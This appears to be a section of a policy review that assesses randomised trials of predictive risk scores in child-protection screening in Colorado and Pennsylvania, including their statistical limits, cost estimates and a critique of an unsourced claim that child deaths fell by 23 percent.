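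The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index was 60 percent lower when screeners had the score, at roughly 16 of 2,583 children compared with roughly 31 of 2,098 in the control group. The children in that worst 1 percent had serious problems, and half of them had a high-priority visit at least every three months. The p-value is 0.004, but the researchers had not registered this test in advance. When researchers choose a cut-off after a trial, they can unintentionally pick one that happens to show a large difference.

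The random assignment also had faults. For a few months the developers' software overwrote some families' status, so the researchers dropped 238 children. A correction in March 2021 gave siblings with no mother on record separate random draws, and if any of them drew the score, the team saw it for all of them. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. The researchers adjusted for the number of siblings in these families. The correction also moved 80 children from the control group to the group with scores. If the researchers assume that none of those 80 later had a relevant hospital visit, the p-value rises to 0.101.

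Other checks support the result. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the score, teams tried to look it up but the software was temporarily unavailable. Those children had about as much later harm as the control group. The score also had no clear effect on less urgent hospital visits, which makes it unlikely that families stopped going to hospital. The researchers had also planned to test cancer visits, as Allegheny's developers did, but there were too few for a useful test.

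Vaithianathan's team built the tool and did the random assignment. She and Putnam-Hornstein led the research programme that included the trial. Grimon and Mills work at other universities and had separate funding. They are unusually open about the trial's faults.

Only 170 of the children, or about 4 percent, were recorded as Black. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap closed when teams had the score. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The test the researchers had registered, which used the whole scale from 1 to 20 instead of splitting it in half, did not show a clear change.

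Giving screeners the score seemed to reduce harm more for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for other children, but each of these differences could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but that result came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data. In its September 2023 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites that year's version of the paper for a statistically significant 56 percent reduction in hospital disparities.

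### Why a score might help without drawing visits to high scorers

Teams were no more likely to investigate when a child had a high score than when the child had a low one, with or without the tool. This is partly because state law requires a visit for some allegations and rules one out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families also already had an open case or had recently been visited. In the year before the report, investigators had visited 30 percent of the children with the highest score.

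Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped teams choose better among families with similar scores. Children whose reports the teams closed had 0.06 standard deviations less later harm when the team had the score (standard error 0.033). Investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent in the control group. These injuries dated from before the visit, which suggests that teams with the score were picking out more children who had already been hurt.

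By a rough calculation, this explanation holds only if the visits had a large effect. Random assignment gave the two groups the same average potential for harm. Teams closed about 70 percent of reports, so if the children they turned away had 0.06 standard deviations less potential for harm, the 30 percent they investigated must have had about 0.14 more. For harm across the whole group to fall by 0.05, investigations must have reduced harm to those children by about 0.17 more than investigations did in the control group. That is more than a third of the difference between children who went into foster care and those who did not, which is a lot to expect from a change in who gets a visit. The true effects are probably smaller than the estimates, as is often the case when a trial is barely large enough to detect its result.

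The researchers looked for evidence of the mechanism in the teams' notes. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody about 63 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for teams without it. They used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", about 69 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent. A model that used the notes to identify which teams had the score did barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.55). Discussions changed slightly, in the direction that the explanation predicts.

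Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. The researchers suggest that the score saved the team from piecing together the family's history, so the team could focus more on the new allegation.

Their mathematical model expresses the same idea. A team sees a signal *m*, which is the child's true risk *r* plus some error ε, and combines it with the average risk α:

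$$\text{estimated risk}=(1-\gamma)\,\alpha+\gamma\,m,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

The noisier the signal, the closer γ is to zero and the more the team treats every child as average. Suppose the true risk and the error have equal variance, so γ is one half. A child whose risk is 2 points above average will then typically seem 1 point above. If the score halves the variance of the error, γ rises to two thirds and the child will typically seem 1.33 points above average, which might be enough to prompt a visit. The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but it assumes that the score reduces the error. The researchers could not rule out that seeing any number on the screen reminded teams to consider the family's history.

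### Simulating a model that decides alone

The trial had no group in which the model made the decisions, because the law would not allow it. Grimon and Mills simulated one using the control group. They ranked the children by score and counted the top 30 percent as investigated, the same share that the teams investigated. Each child then fell into one of four groups.

| | Model would investigate | Model would close the report |
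|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm, as if losing the visit did no damage |
| **Team closed the report** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm | Use the recorded harm |

For a child whom only the model would have investigated, the simulated harm is

$$\max(y_i-R,\ H_{\min})$$

where *y* is the child's recorded harm, *R* is the assumed benefit of a visit, and *H*min is the index for a child with no relevant hospital visits. If a visit reduces harm by 0.5, for example, a child with an index of 0.8 ends up at 0.3, while a child already at the minimum stays there.

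The simulation favours the model, since it assumes that the visits the model would have cancelled had done no good. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the model alone whenever the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation. The difference was within the margin of error, so the model alone would probably not have done much better. The simulation also tests only this model, which predicts removal from old records. A hypothetical rule that always picked the 30 percent of children who would later suffer most harm did better than the teams if a visit reduced harm by more than 0.5 standard deviations.

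A second exercise tested whether the county should add a default like Allegheny's for high scorers. When teams did not have the score, children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average, so a default might have protected some of them. When teams had the score, the figure was only 0.1. The high-scoring children whose reports these teams closed mostly turned out to be at ordinary risk, so a default would have less to correct. The difference between the two figures is uncertain (p = 0.070) because few children fell into this group.

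The researchers also found that relying on the model alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the score. It would not have reduced harm to those children any more than teams with the score did.

### What the tool cost and what it might save

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills measured its value with the marginal value of public funds, which is

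$$\frac{\text{what the benefits are worth to the people who receive them}}{\text{what the policy costs the government, after savings}}$$

The researchers assumed that roughly 20 fewer children in the worst 1 percent meant 20 fewer maltreated children. At the lower-bound public cost of $62,500 each, that saves $1.25 million. Because the savings exceed the policy's cost, economists call its value infinite. If the county saved only a quarter as much, it would still save $312,500.

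The estimate depends on the test of extreme harm that the researchers had not registered. The county would need to prevent maltreatment of about five children to recover the first two years' cost. But a child can have many hospital visits without being maltreated, or be maltreated without being in the worst 1 percent. The researchers also say that many children in the trial may already have been victims, in which case some of the public costs could no longer be avoided. The tool could recover its cost with a much smaller effect than the trial found, but the trial can't show that the tool reduced maltreatment by even that much.

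### An earlier Colorado trial and the Northampton trial

In a 2022 paper, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman reported another randomised trial of a similar tool, which tested whether access to it changes caseworkers' investigation decisions. According to *Better Together?*, the main difference in design is that the Fitzpatrick trial randomised the score by team and day, so a family reported again got a new random draw. This matters because children in the Grimon and Mills trial averaged 2.2 reports. If a control family has two more reports, the chance that no team ever sees its score is only one in four. As teams see scores for more control families, the two groups become more alike.

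That design can still show whether a team decides differently on the day it sees a score, but it is much weaker for measuring what happens to children over the following year. The 2022 study also did not use hospital records or examine effects on different groups of children. The filmed Douglas County meetings, in which a score rarely changed a decision, came from a trial that also assigned access to the score by team.

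In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues tested the score at a later stage. They gave it to supervisors deciding which child protection investigations needed closer scrutiny, not to the staff who decide whether to open one. The trial therefore can't show whether the score improves hotline screening, which FREOPP says the county's tool supports. Later maltreatment reports fell among the children whose supervisors had the score, while removals and services rose for those at highest predicted risk. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

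Fewer later reports may mean that the extra services made children safer. The extra removals could also explain part of the fall, since nobody at home can mistreat a child who no longer lives there, and relatives, neighbours and teachers who used to call may lose touch with the family. That part of the fall would not show that the children were better off. Whether they were depends on how foster care affects children in borderline cases, and the studies from Illinois, Michigan and Sweden disagree about this.

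| Study | Who saw the score | Comparison | Agency's decisions | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services, first AFST | Hotline screeners | Before and after | Same share investigated, more cases opened | No fall in re-reports after closed reports |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services, second AFST | Hotline screeners | Before and after, with a control group | Slightly more investigated, mainly at high scores | Fewer removals, and fewer re-reports except at the highest risk |
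| *Better Together?* | Screening teams | Randomised by household | No change in the share investigated or in removals | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm, no clear change in re-reports |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors of investigations | Randomised | More removals and services at the highest risk | Fewer later reports |

The two randomised trials that followed children over time both found some benefit, but in different ways. In Northampton, supervisors responded to high scores by doing more for those children. In Colorado, teams did not do more for high scorers, and the benefit seems to have come from choosing better among all families. The difference may be due to the stage at which the score was used, since a supervisor can respond to a high score by ordering services, while a screening team can act only on an allegation that meets the legal standard.

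The Colorado trial did not detect a rise in removals, but it could easily have missed one. The estimated change was 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, and the trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change. It could also have missed effects as large as those in Northampton among the few highest scorers.

The results on re-reports might also agree more than the table suggests. In Colorado, re-reports fell by an estimated 5 percent overall. Those from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from school staff rose by 7.6 percent, but all three changes could be chance. If police reports are more reliable, as Grimon and Mills argue, the total could hide a real improvement. Northampton's trial has no published hospital results to compare with its reports, so nobody can yet tell whether the two trials measured the same kind of benefit.

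Before the Northampton trial, *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) described research on these tools as having "divergent findings with low external validity", meaning the results may not apply elsewhere. The second trial adds evidence but does not remove that problem, because it tested a different decision in a different state.

### The claim that deaths fell by 23 percent

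FREOPP's June 2026 paper makes the much stronger claim that introducing the tool in Allegheny "has been associated with a 23 percent reduction" in children's deaths and near-deaths, and a fall of about 20 percent in re-reports. The claim appears in the summary without a source, and the section on Allegheny does not mention deaths. The section on evidence credits reductions in deaths to a framework from the campaign Safe and Stable Futures.

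The campaign's leaflet lists both figures under the heading "Results", with "-23%" for near-deaths and deaths and "-20%" for re-reports, but it names no county, period or study. Its paragraph on Allegheny gives the benefits as better identification of high-risk cases, fewer unnecessary investigations of low-risk families and smaller disparities. Safe and Stable Futures therefore does not attribute the 23 percent to Allegheny in the leaflet, and the figure's origin is unknown.

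The county itself does not claim that deaths fell by nearly a quarter. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* lists effects on who gets an investigation, on racial gaps and on how screeners use the score. If the county had found such a fall in deaths, it would have had every reason to publish it. Neither Stanford evaluation measured deaths. The federal brief that FREOPP cites in support of these tools, ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), says they have the "potential to improve child safety" but gives no figure for deaths.

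Allegheny's records also contain too few cases to support the 23 percent figure. The 21 deaths and near-deaths that came more than 50 days after a report occurred over nearly five years, or about four a year. A 23 percent fall would leave about 16 over the next period of the same length. If the underlying rate had not changed, a fall at least that large would still happen by chance about one time in four.

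A shorter comparison would be even less reliable. Pennsylvania changed its child protection law at the end of 2014, so Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used only reports from January 2015 onwards as their main baseline. At about four cases a year, that 19-month baseline would contain about seven deaths and near-deaths, and a 23 percent fall would be a difference of fewer than two children. The county could count more cases by including children whose injuries prompted the first call, but a score at the hotline could not have prevented those injuries.

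The tool also seems unlikely to have had so large an effect just by changing the number of investigations. About half of these cases, ten or eleven of the 21, were in the first AFST's top group. With the tool, the investigation rate rose by 12 percentage points for reports in that group and fell by 12 for the rest, so about one more of the high-scoring children and about one fewer of the others would have had a visit. Even if every visit saved a child, the total would barely change. Screeners might have prevented more deaths by choosing better among families with similar scores, as the Colorado teams seem to have done, but nobody has measured this in Allegheny.

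A real fall of 23 percent would matter, but a single county has too few deaths and near-deaths to detect it reliably. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a before-and-after comparison of two equal periods would need about 260 deaths and near-deaths in the first period. Allegheny would take about 60 years to record that many at its earlier rate. A study could gather enough cases only by pooling records from many agencies or whole states.
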